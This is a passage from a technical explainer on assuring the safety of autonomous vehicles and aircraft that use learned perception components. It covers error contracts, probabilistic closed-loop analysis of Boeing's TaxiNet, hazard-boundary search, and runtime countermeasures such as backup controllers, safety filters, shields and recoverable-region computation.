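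One of the example requirements from Agogino and colleagues does deal with sequences. The component must receive an image every 0.2 seconds and classify at least half of the images correctly over each second. This rules out a long unbroken run of mistakes, but it permits two misclassified images in every five, and both errors can be in the same direction. If the component misreads the heading by 10 degrees in both, the aircraft drifts about 14 centimetres each second and uses up its margin in eleven seconds.

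A better contract requires that heading errors to one side, each multiplied by its duration and summed until the aircraft has returned to the line, total less than 17 degree-seconds. Errors to the other side shouldn't be subtracted from this total, because the aircraft fully follows a long, small error but barely responds to a brief, large one. Since the formula assumes a constant error, engineers would still have to test the contract in simulation with errors that grow and shrink.

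### Calculating the effect of a network's real errors

A neural network that processes camera images will sometimes exceed any strict bound on its error. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that contracts can't quantify how safe the system is when that happens. The alternative is to measure the network's errors and calculate where they take the aircraft.

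Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and recorded how often it put images from each true class into each estimated class, in a table called a *confusion matrix*. For example, the aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 of the images. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

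These probabilities replace both the camera and the network, so the size of the network does not affect the analysis. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, they form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

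TaxiNet put 62% of the images in the right position class and 70% in the right heading class. Its position accuracy was 84% for images taken on the centreline but 36% for those taken at the far right, where a mistake is most dangerous. The paper suggests this is because training mostly used runs along the centreline.

The published probabilities are enough to follow one run of mistakes by hand:

| Step | True state | Network's reading | Probability | Result |
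|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the line, straight | On the line, pointing left | 0.842 × 0.304 = 26% | Aircraft turns right and moves right of the line |
| 2 | Right of the line, pointing right | On the line, straight | 0.339 × 0.377 = 13% | Aircraft carries on to the far right |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | On the line, straight | 0.240 × 0.377 = 9% | Aircraft leaves the taxiway |

None of these readings puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, a mistake TaxiNet almost never made. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.3%, or 1 in 340. Agogino and colleagues use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of *ever* leaving the taxiway, so the probability of this one sequence in the first three steps is already too high.

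The multiplication treats successive misreadings as independent, as the Markov chain does. Real misreadings often share a cause, such as a shadow that stays in view. If every condition that produced the third misreading also produced the first two, the probability of the sequence would be 9% instead of 0.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the related assumptions that the images are independent samples representing the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change.

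They also tested a check that rejects an image when activity inside the network matches a pattern associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and stops after too many rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those images rose from 70% to 76%. Using the published figures for those images, the chance of the run of mistakes in the table falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a useful gain, but 0.2% is still too high, and a shadow that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next one too.

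The probabilities come from limited data (629 images for the far right), so the study also computed confidence intervals for the results. Calculating the probability for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, but two hours was not enough to compute the intervals beyond four steps.

### Separating the conditions

Watson and colleagues partly addressed the problem of shared causes in 2025 by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and building a separate confusion matrix for each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

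| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single matrix for all the images, as the 2023 study did. This treats the light as if it could change at every step, so the resulting figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An engineer could respond to this split by adding an operating condition that the network may steer only in bright light, or by adding a requirement on its performance in the dark. Even 3% is far above the 0.1% in the example requirement, although some of it comes from the 10% of starts that may be off the line.

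The same paper shows that the probability of failure depends on the track as well as the lighting. In an idealised simulation of a small racing car, the worst-case probability of failure was 7% on a track with four right turns and 34% on one with four left turns. An accuracy requirement averaged over all turns would hide this difference.

Engineers rarely know in advance how often the light will change, so the paper gives a contract-like rule that covers any sequence of stretches. If every stretch that starts in condition φ fails with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends with the aircraft in φ again, then the probability of a failure during k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With an illustrative ε of 1%, the bound for twenty stretches is about 18%, so a network that looks adequate for one stretch may not be adequate for a whole trip.

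The verifier by Akinwande and colleagues produces a proof rather than a probability. The proof depends on how realistic the verifier's generated images are, while the Markov chain depends on how representative the recorded images are.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour before the network exists

A confusion matrix requires a trained network and goes out of date when the network is retrained, but engineers often need the requirement earlier. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE (from "ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope"), a method that looks for dangerous behaviour without reference to any particular network. It generates artificial outputs for the component and simulates how the rest of the vehicle responds.

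MLCSHE searches for scenarios and the learned component's outputs together because neither is dangerous alone. A car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian still stops, so the mistake may be harmless. The researchers tested MLCSHE on the obstacle detector of Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Seven settings, such as weather and road shape, described each scenario, and eleven numbers described each of up to two detected objects, for a total of 29 dimensions.

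In early trials, the search set a new position for each object at every time step, and the objects moved at random. The researchers then had it set only the first and last positions and filled in the rest along a straight line, so each invented mistake persists and moves smoothly. This suits looking for sustained errors, but it largely leaves out flicker, where a detector repeatedly loses a car and finds it again.

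MLCSHE keeps one population of scenarios and another of output sequences. It pairs members of each with promising members of the other, simulates the pairs, and breeds new members from the best. The best pairs are those near the hazard boundary, not those with the worst crashes. The researchers defined this boundary as the place where 10% of similar pairs are unsafe. They used a percentage because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, so a pair that is safe in one run may be unsafe in the next.

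The researchers repeated each search ten times, with a budget of 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each per search. MLCSHE found on average 167 distinct pairs within 0.10 of the 10% threshold, compared with 67 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and fewer than one for random search. Within 0.05, MLCSHE averaged 40 and the ordinary algorithm 37, too close to show which was better. Within 0.03, the ordinary algorithm found 12 and MLCSHE none. MLCSHE is therefore better for mapping the boundary broadly than for locating a point on it precisely.

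Engineers can turn such a map into a contract for the detector. If hazards begin when the detector misses a stationary car for 0.8 seconds at a given speed, engineers might require it never to miss one for more than 0.5 seconds (illustrative figures). The contract still applies after they retrain the detector, but not after they change the planner or the brakes, because these also determine when hazards begin.

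The main weakness is the 10% threshold, because few people would accept a requirement that allowed one dangerous approach in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate at a single point is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 simulations without a violation, or 250 hours at five minutes each. The map also consists of sampled points, so it cannot rule out a hazard between them. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) followed this work with models that forecast violations during operation, which gives the system another chance to detect hazards the search missed.

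### When one model does everything

All these contracts depend on an output that engineers can compare with the truth, such as a heading or the position of a car. An *end-to-end* model, such as a vision-language-action model, maps sensor inputs directly to commands and has no such output. The model may represent the distance to the centreline internally, but engineers don't know where or in what form, so they cannot set a limit on it.

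The limits therefore have to apply to both the model's commands and the vehicle's physical state. In the table of contracts, the rows for the network and the controller merge into one, with a guarantee about the steering command. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees outward and turning back at 10 degrees per second drifts another 0.44 metres before it is straight. To keep the aircraft within 2 metres of the line, the contract could require full steering towards the line whenever the aircraft points 10 degrees outward and is more than 1.56 metres away. Checking this requires another source for the position and heading, such as satellite navigation, because the model doesn't report either.

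With this change, engineers no longer have to work out which perception errors matter, since a mistake that never affects a command cannot break the contract. The methods above can also be adapted. Watson and colleagues allow the table of probabilities to contain any kind of estimate, so engineers could record how often each true state leads to each command. Sharifi and colleagues mention steering angles as a possible output for their search. But a model that follows instructions may issue different commands in the same place, and a model with memory may respond to images from several seconds ago. The Markov chain would have to include the instruction and the history in its state, and engineers would need test images for every combination.

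Traffic rules are harder to specify than distances. For example, a vehicle must remain stopped for a school bus while the bus's signals are on. A modular system has a perception output for those signals, and a contract can require that output to be correct. An end-to-end model has no such output, so engineers have to either add a separate detector, which will probably be another learned component with its own contract, or train the model to report the signals alongside its commands. However, a correct report doesn't guarantee a correct command unless the system computes the command from the report.

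Limits on commands also take effect later. For the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, a contract could require an obstacle detector to report a stationary obstacle at 60 metres. If the detector misses it and another sensor reveals the failure at once, the car has 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before it must brake. A limit on the end-to-end model's braking command need not take effect until 25 metres, because the model may have good reason not to brake before then, and at 25 metres there is no time left for a second attempt.

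## Choosing a countermeasure

A contract limits the errors a learned component may make, but it doesn't specify what should happen when the component exceeds the limit. The system can switch to a backup controller, correct the command, permit only actions from a precomputed list, continue at lower speed or with fewer functions, stop, or call a human. The choice depends mainly on which safe state the machine can reach and how much harm an unnecessary intervention does.

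Sometimes engineers shouldn't add a countermeasure. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements, or where ordinary methods can verify the primary controller. Runtime assurance costs money, adds parts that can fail, and gives an attacker more to exploit. If a simple, verified controller can taxi the aircraft well enough, engineers should use it instead of the network.

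### Switching to a backup controller

In a switching design, the actuators receive either the primary controller's command or the backup controller's, never a mixture. The decision module applies Sha's test to the state one step ahead. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues give, at every time step the module:

1. reads the present state and the primary controller's proposed command;
2. predicts the state that this command would produce one step later;
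3. checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system inside the required envelope from there;
4. passes the command if it could, and otherwise sends the backup controller's command instead.

The car in the emergency-braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. With an illustrative time step of 0.1 seconds, it covers 2 metres per step. At 27.5 metres from the obstacle, a command to hold this speed would leave the car 25.5 metres away, which is still enough room to stop, so the module passes the command. At 25.5 metres, the same command would leave only 23.5 metres, so the module applies the brakes and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

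A module that checked only the current state would pass the command at 25.5 metres, because the car could still stop from there. It would then brake at 23.5 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 5 metres per second.

For the third step, the module can use a region that engineers computed in advance, or it can simulate the backup manoeuvre on the spot. With simulation, nobody has to verify the backup controller. The system stores each manoeuvre that succeeds in simulation, and if the controller later produces an unsafe manoeuvre or none, the system follows the stored one to its end. Hobbs and colleagues note that even a black-box controller can therefore produce the backup manoeuvres. The simulation still has to be accurate, and the manoeuvre has to end in a state that the system can hold indefinitely.

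Switching fails if both controllers have the same weakness. For example, if the backup controller steers the taxiing aircraft using the same camera as the network, it is no help when something covers the lens.

### Returning control

The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. In an *unlatched* design, the primary controller resumes as soon as the condition that triggered the switch ends. This is simple, but it can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*.

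Suppose the taxiing aircraft's network misreads the heading by 3 degrees and reports that the aircraft is on the line. The aircraft drifts outward at about 0.26 metres per second. At 1.5 metres from the line, a backup controller that uses satellite navigation takes over and steers back at the same angle. If the network regains control as soon as the aircraft is within 1.5 metres again, control switches between them about every 0.6 seconds and the aircraft wobbles along the limit. These figures are illustrative and use the speed and turn rate given earlier. Hobbs and colleagues say that this rapid switching, called chattering, wears actuators, interrupts on-board equipment and gives passengers an abrupt ride.

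The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. If the network regains control only when the aircraft is within 0.5 metres of the line, control switches about every 4.4 seconds. That is easier on the steering, but the network's heading is still wrong, so the aircraft zigzags all the way down the taxiway.

A *latched* design keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition holds. The condition might be that a fixed time has passed, that the system has reached a particular state, or that a human has assessed the problem. A workable return rule for the aircraft combines several of these:

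1. When the backup controller takes over, the decision module records the fact and the time.
2. The backup controller stays in charge until the aircraft is within 0.5 metres of the line.
3. The module then applies the one-step test to the network's current command and checks that no monitor still reports a fault.
4. If both checks succeed, the network resumes.
5. After three takeovers in a minute, the backup controller keeps control until a human restores the network.

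In the example, the third takeover comes about 18 seconds after the first. What happens next depends on the type of backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *recovery controllers*, which only get the system out of danger, from *reversionary controllers*, which can finish the task at lower performance. With only a recovery controller, the aircraft has to stop and wait.

### Auto GCAS: acting at the last moment

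The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since late 2014, is the best-known example of switching. Its one backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the system starts the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

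The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

"Do not interfere" therefore had to be defined numerically. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before even the automatic manoeuvre would scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300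 metres in 1.5 seconds.

To satisfy "do no harm", the designers listed situations in which the manoeuvre must not start, including aerial refuelling, flying too slowly, and any failure in a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The designers accepted that each of these exceptions leaves the aircraft unprotected for a time.

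Castrejon's Air Force Research Laboratory article *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (about 2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft, and the total may well have risen since. These saves are strong evidence that a last-moment switch can work in service, although the figures come without a count of needless activations or of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The primary controller in these cases was a human pilot, so they show little about how often a learned controller would trigger the manoeuvre.

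### Correcting the command

A *safety filter* changes the primary controller's command only as far as safety requires. For the taxiing aircraft, a filter could limit the sideways speed towards the edge to half the remaining distance per second. With 1 metre left, the aircraft could move outward at 0.5 metres per second, which at its taxiing speed is a heading of about 6 degrees. With 0.2 metres left, the limit would be about 1 degree. If the network tried to steer 10 degrees outward with 1 metre left, the filter would reduce this to 6 degrees. It would pass any command to steer inward unchanged. (The figures are illustrative.)

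The limit tightens gradually, which avoids sudden switching and chattering. Engineers can set the correction to begin early and gently, or late and abruptly. They usually derive the limit from a *barrier function*, a formula whose value reaches zero at the edge of the recoverable region.

Filters suit systems where the primary controller is entirely unknown and interruptions are unwelcome. Hobbs and colleagues' article gives the example of the Robotarium, a laboratory whose small robots anyone can program over the internet. Checking every user's code beforehand would take too long, so a filter adjusts the commands just enough to prevent collisions. The robots otherwise behave as the user intended, which matters because users are running experiments.

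Correction needs a more detailed model than switching does, because the filter has to calculate how each possible command would change the margin. Sometimes no permitted command exists, for instance when a gust has already pushed the system past the limit. One algorithm in the same article then switches to the backup controller, so a system with a filter may still need one.

### Guardrails: blending commands in flight

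Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a method between switching and correction. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the primary controller's command with the backup controller's:

command = (1 − λ) × primary + λ × backup

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began the manoeuvre now. λ is fixed at 1 once h reaches zero. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. Control shifts to the backup controller as h falls, and the backup controller has full control when h reaches zero.

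For example, suppose that h is a time in seconds and β is 0.7. The pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, while the backup controller commands a roll of 20 degrees per second away from it (all illustrative):

| Margin h | Weight λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3% | 38 degrees per second towards the area |
| 2 s | 25% | 25 degrees per second towards |
| 1 s | 50% | 10 degrees per second towards |
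| 0.15 s | 90% | 14 degrees per second away |

Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. A car can pass a post on the left or on the right, but the average of the two commands drives it into the post. Guardrails gets its guarantee from λ reaching 1 at the limit, where the commands are no longer averaged. The guarantee also assumes that the model used to compute h is correct. This model treats the aircraft as a point mass with no wind, which makes it quick to run but leaves out much of how a jet flies.

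The researchers tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and location, separately and in combination. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried first to climb above that range and then to descend below it.

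The altitude and location limits held, and the paper reports success on all 14 points. But the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails had capped the *commanded* g-force at 4 g, and the real aircraft overshot the command. If the required envelope is at most 4 g, this overshoot violates it. The researchers propose a lower cap or a better model of the actuators.

Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down because the pilot and the backup controller kept pushing against each other. A steeper rise in λ would reduce the bobbing but also the pilot's control, which the researchers preferred to preserve. Guardrails also began to act rather far above the floor, which is a nuisance by Auto GCAS's standard.

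These flights are good evidence that blending can work on a full-size aircraft, but weaker evidence that it can work with learned controllers, because a network's output can jump between extremes faster than a pilot can move a stick. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops such safety technology commercially, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

### Permitting only listed actions

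The system can keep a list of safe commands for each state instead of calculating a correction. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes small verified components called *enforcers* that do this for a drone inside a virtual fence. An enforcer passes the proposed command if it is on the list for the drone's present state, and otherwise substitutes one that is.

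A command belongs on the list of safe commands only if it leads to a state that also has at least one safe command. The list therefore has to allow for inertia. If the drone can travel 0.3 metres before the next check and another 0.4 metres while reversing direction (illustrative figures), the enforcer has to turn it back 0.7 metres from the fence. In a corner, only directions that lead away from both sides are safe.

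A safe command also has to arrive on time, and unverified software may run late or never finish. The researchers added a *temporal enforcer*, which reserves a little computing time before each deadline and uses it to issue a default command, such as "hover", if no other command is ready. They tested the scheme on a small indoor drone that a person flew with a game controller. The component that ran late was the safety check, because it used a logic solver with no guaranteed maximum running time. When the solver took too long, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence. The paper gives no count of flights or late checks.

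A late command may still arrive after the default one. The late command is based on old sensor readings, so de Niza and colleagues let engineers decide for each application whether to use it. Discarding it is usually safer, since a new one will arrive in the next period.

### Shielding as a game

A list of permitted actions is especially useful in reinforcement learning, because the system has to learn by trying actions whose results it doesn't know. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed computing the list automatically and using it both during and after training. A later survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2022), explains the computation as a game. The learner chooses an action, the environment responds in any way the model allows, and the learner loses if the system ever becomes unsafe. The *shield*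 permits exactly those actions after which the learner can still keep the system safe forever, whichever of these responses the environment makes.

An illustrative warehouse example shows how this works. A corridor has three squares in a row. Square 1 is at the entrance, square 3 is a dead end, and a small alcove opens off square 2. A robot works in the corridor, and a forklift may drive in from outside but doesn't fit in the alcove. Each turn, the robot moves one square or stays, and then the forklift does the same. They must never collide.

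The computation starts by marking every state in which the robot and the forklift have collided. It then marks any state in which, whatever the robot does, the forklift can reach a marked state. It repeats the second step until a pass marks no more states.

The first pass marks the state with the robot on square 3 and the forklift on square 2, because the robot cannot get past and the forklift can hit it if it stays. The second pass marks the state with the robot on square 3 and the forklift on square 1, because the robot can no longer guarantee that it will avoid a collision. If the robot stays, the forklift can move to square 2, which creates the state already marked. If the robot moves to square 2, the forklift can hit it there.

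The shield then permits these actions:

| Robot's position | Forklift outside | Forklift on square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | Move to square 2 | Already collided |
| Square 2 | Stay, or enter the alcove | Enter the alcove |
| Alcove | Stay, or move to square 2 | Stay |
| Square 3 | Move to square 2 | None |

The shield can act before or after the robot chooses an action. When the robot is on square 2, a *pre-shield* gives it only the permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets it choose any action, but replaces a move to square 3 with a permitted action such as staying.

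The table also shows how restrictive a worst-case guarantee can be. The robot can never enter square 3, even when the forklift is outside, because the forklift might drive in on the same turn. If the robot's job is to deliver parts there, the shield makes the job impossible. Engineers could install a gate that delays the forklift, add this delay to the model and recompute the shield.

Alternatively, they could use a *probabilistic shield*, which blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. If the forklift enters on one turn in a hundred, a quick visit to square 3 carries at most a 1% risk, so a shield with a 2% threshold would allow it. Over 100 visits, however, the chance that the forklift traps the robot at least once could be as high as 63%, so a threshold for each action can't replace a limit on the risk of the whole job.

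Könighofer and colleagues identify the need for a model as a central difficulty. If the real forklift can move two squares in a turn, the table above is wrong and the shield will permit fatal moves. The number of states also grows quickly. A floor of 400 squares with one robot and one forklift has 160,000 combinations of positions, and a second forklift raises this to 64 million. Computing the safe actions during operation avoids storing them for every combination, but the online method in the survey has no guaranteed maximum running time, so it suits a robot that can safely wait for the answer.

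### Reduced operation

Slowing down often gives every other countermeasure more time and distance to work. The car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second needs just over 6 metres from 10 metres per second. If the taxiing aircraft halves its speed, it can tolerate a heading error of 3 degrees for about 11 seconds instead of 6. The learned component stays in use, so a false alarm only causes a delay. This makes reduced speed a good response to weak evidence, as when Waymo's cars slow down because they may be in a construction zone.

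Engineers can also remove functions. A vehicle might keep to its lane but no longer overtake, or stay off freeways until somebody has fixed a fault. An insulin pump could switch from its learned controller to a fixed background dose set by a clinician.

Reduced operation works only if going slower or running fewer functions lowers the danger. A slow car on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and a fixed-wing aircraft that slows too much loses lift. Reduced operation also does not help when the error concerns a rule, because a car that passes a school bus that is loading children breaks the law even at half speed.

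### Stopping

Stopping is attractive because a stopped state is usually easy to maintain and verify. Hobbs and colleagues give standing still as the natural safe state for ground vehicles and for aircraft that can land vertically. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller has to fly a safe circle instead, which it can do only while it has fuel. A spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit without thrust.

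Even on the ground, safety depends on where and when the vehicle stops. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company at the time. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In its recall filing the following month, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the road, but here it did harm because the software had misclassified the collision. Engineers therefore have to decide what the system must confirm before it starts each countermeasure. Before any movement after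 a collision, it must confirm, among other things, that nobody is under or against the vehicle. If the sensors can't establish this, the vehicle should stay still and call for help.

Staying still can also be the wrong response. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said a few days later that it had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

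If dozens of cars in a fleet wait at junctions for a minute at the same time, they can block a city's streets, including for fire engines. A safety analysis that considers one vehicle at a time would miss this, because a single car waiting that long is only a nuisance. The envelope for a fleet needs a limit on how many vehicles may stop in one area, and a countermeasure for when that limit is reached, such as ending trips early and sending cars off the main roads.

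### Calling a human

A human can handle situations nobody foresaw, but needs information, time and authority to act. Castrejon describes a favourable case in which two test aircraft at Edwards, including the X-62, confine experimental software to a range of flight conditions narrower than the aircraft's real limits. If the software leaves this range, control passes to a pilot on board. The narrower range gives the pilot a margin to recover the aircraft, and the pilot is expecting the handover.

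The student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016 is the opposite case. A recorded voice warned "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but the student could not respond. The automatic manoeuvre began at about the time of the third call. A system that calls a human therefore needs a second countermeasure that starts automatically if the human doesn't respond, while there is still enough time for it to work.

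Another weakness of remote staff is that a few people serve many vehicles. Suppose that 20 assistants each answer two requests a minute, and a blackout makes 1,000 cars request help at once. The last car would wait 25 minutes. Staffing for an average day does not protect against an event that affects every car at once. A quick answer may also be wrong, as when the assistant in Michigan told a Waymo car that the school bus ahead had no active signals.

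### Matching the countermeasure to the process

Most systems need several countermeasures, and these can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore cross the fence while avoiding the ground. An integrated design considers the dangers together and rejects any manoeuvre that avoids one by causing another. It finds better manoeuvres but costs more and takes longer to develop. For an aircraft with two or three limits of very different severity, the modular design is probably enough.

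The consequences of a false alarm should determine how readily a countermeasure acts. Lift doors can reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction, because a false alarm delays passengers by only a few seconds. Auto GCAS has to wait until the last moment, because needless activations would lead pilots to turn it off. The table applies this reasoning to the earlier examples. Its entries are only starting points for a hazard analysis.

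| Physical process | Available safe state | Suitable countermeasure | Cost of a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | Stationary on the taxiway | Correct the steering; slow down; stop if the fault persists | Delay, and a blocked taxiway |
| Car approaching an obstacle | Stationary before the obstacle | Switch to full braking | Possible collision from behind |
| Car after a collision | Stationary where it is, until somebody has checked around it | Stay still and call a human | Blocked lane |
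| Driverless fleet in a blackout | Parked away from junctions | Treat dark signals as four-way stops; end trips early | Stranded passengers |
| Fast jet near the ground | Climbing with wings level | Switch to a fixed pull-up at the last moment | Interrupted mission; pilots turn the system off |
| Fixed-wing aircraft near a geofence | Level circling, while fuel lasts | Blend in a level turn | Less freedom to manoeuvre |
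| Small drone inside a fence | Hovering, while the battery lasts | Permit only listed commands; hover by default | Lost time and battery charge |
| Warehouse robot on a known floor | A spot that other vehicles cannot enter | Shield | Deliveries not made |
| Insulin pump | None that lasts; a fixed dose for a limited time | Revert to the fixed dose and alert the wearer | Poorer glucose control, and alarms that the wearer learns to ignore |

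## Computing where the countermeasure still works

A system can still be inside the required envelope when it is too late for a countermeasure to keep it there. Engineers therefore have to compute the recoverable region, the set of states from which the countermeasure still works, before they can decide when it must start.

The goal is to find a set of states that lies entirely inside the envelope and is *forward invariant* under the countermeasure. Once the state is in such a set, it stays there as long as the countermeasure is acting. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability kernel* for the largest region that any permitted commands could achieve.

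Finding some invariant set is usually easy, since the states where the system is stationary and clear of every obstacle often form one. But a small set interferes with the system's task. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a busy highway. The hard part is finding a set large enough to be useful without needing too much computation.

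### The braking car

Suppose a car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can recover only if

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, this distance is 10 metres. (These figures, and the variations on them below, are illustrative.)

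The car's margin is h = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, the distance d shrinks at v metres per second. The stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks at the same rate, so h stays constant. A car that starts with a margin of 2 metres therefore stops 2 metres short of the obstacle. More generally, the set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under full braking. A car with a negative margin will crash, because braking cannot make h positive again. The formula assumes that braking starts at once, and any reaction delay reduces the margin by the distance the car covers before it brakes.

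The car has an exact formula because it has only two state variables and one possible manoeuvre. For most systems, engineers have to accept a smaller region or do more computation.

### Lyapunov sublevel sets

A *Lyapunov function* V is a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases while the backup controller is running. A *sublevel set* contains all the states in which V is at most some number c. Since V cannot increase, a system that starts in this set stays in it. Engineers therefore have to show that V never increases and that the sublevel set fits inside the envelope.

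In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a controller pulls an object back to a central point as a damped spring would. The object's position p and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration is −p − v. The Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

Differentiating V and substituting the acceleration gives dV/dt = −0.2p² − 2v², which is never positive. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the permitted square.

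During operation, the decision module only has to evaluate one short formula, but the ellipse leaves out many states from which the controller could recover. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, while a direct calculation shows that the same controller would keep the object inside the square from about 94% of it. A decision module that relied on the ellipse would reject more than a quarter of those recoverable states.

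The loss is greater if engineers apply the Lyapunov condition to the primary controller as well. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that this makes every smaller sublevel set invariant too. The primary controller could then never raise V, even when the object is far from any limit.

Finding V is usually difficult. Hobbs and colleagues note that software can search for it automatically if polynomials describe the system's motion, but that the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

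### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The system can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does with its pull-up, instead of using a region described in advance. The simulated path must stay inside the envelope and end in a small set already known to be invariant. Hobbs and colleagues call this approach *implicit* and a region described by a formula *explicit*. Even for a complex system, a single simulation usually takes a manageable amount of computation, and if the surroundings change, engineers only need to update the simulation's parameters.

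A real system will not follow the simulated path exactly, so engineers compute the *forward-reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at each moment, given bounds on the uncertainty. Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the car stops after 9.1 to 11.1 metres. If the obstacle is 12 metres away, the car stops short of it on every possible path and the check succeeds. If the obstacle is 11 metres away, the check fails, although the car would usually stop in time.

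The exact set is often hard to compute, so the software encloses it in a simpler shape. One method that Hobbs and colleagues describe draws a box around it, using one simulation of a related system with twice as many variables. The box is a safe overestimate, but it may contain combinations that never occur together, such as an aircraft's largest offset and its steepest outward heading. Predictions also become more sensitive to errors as the manoeuvre gets longer. Engineers can shorten the simulation by letting it end in a larger set, and a Lyapunov ellipse is a good candidate.

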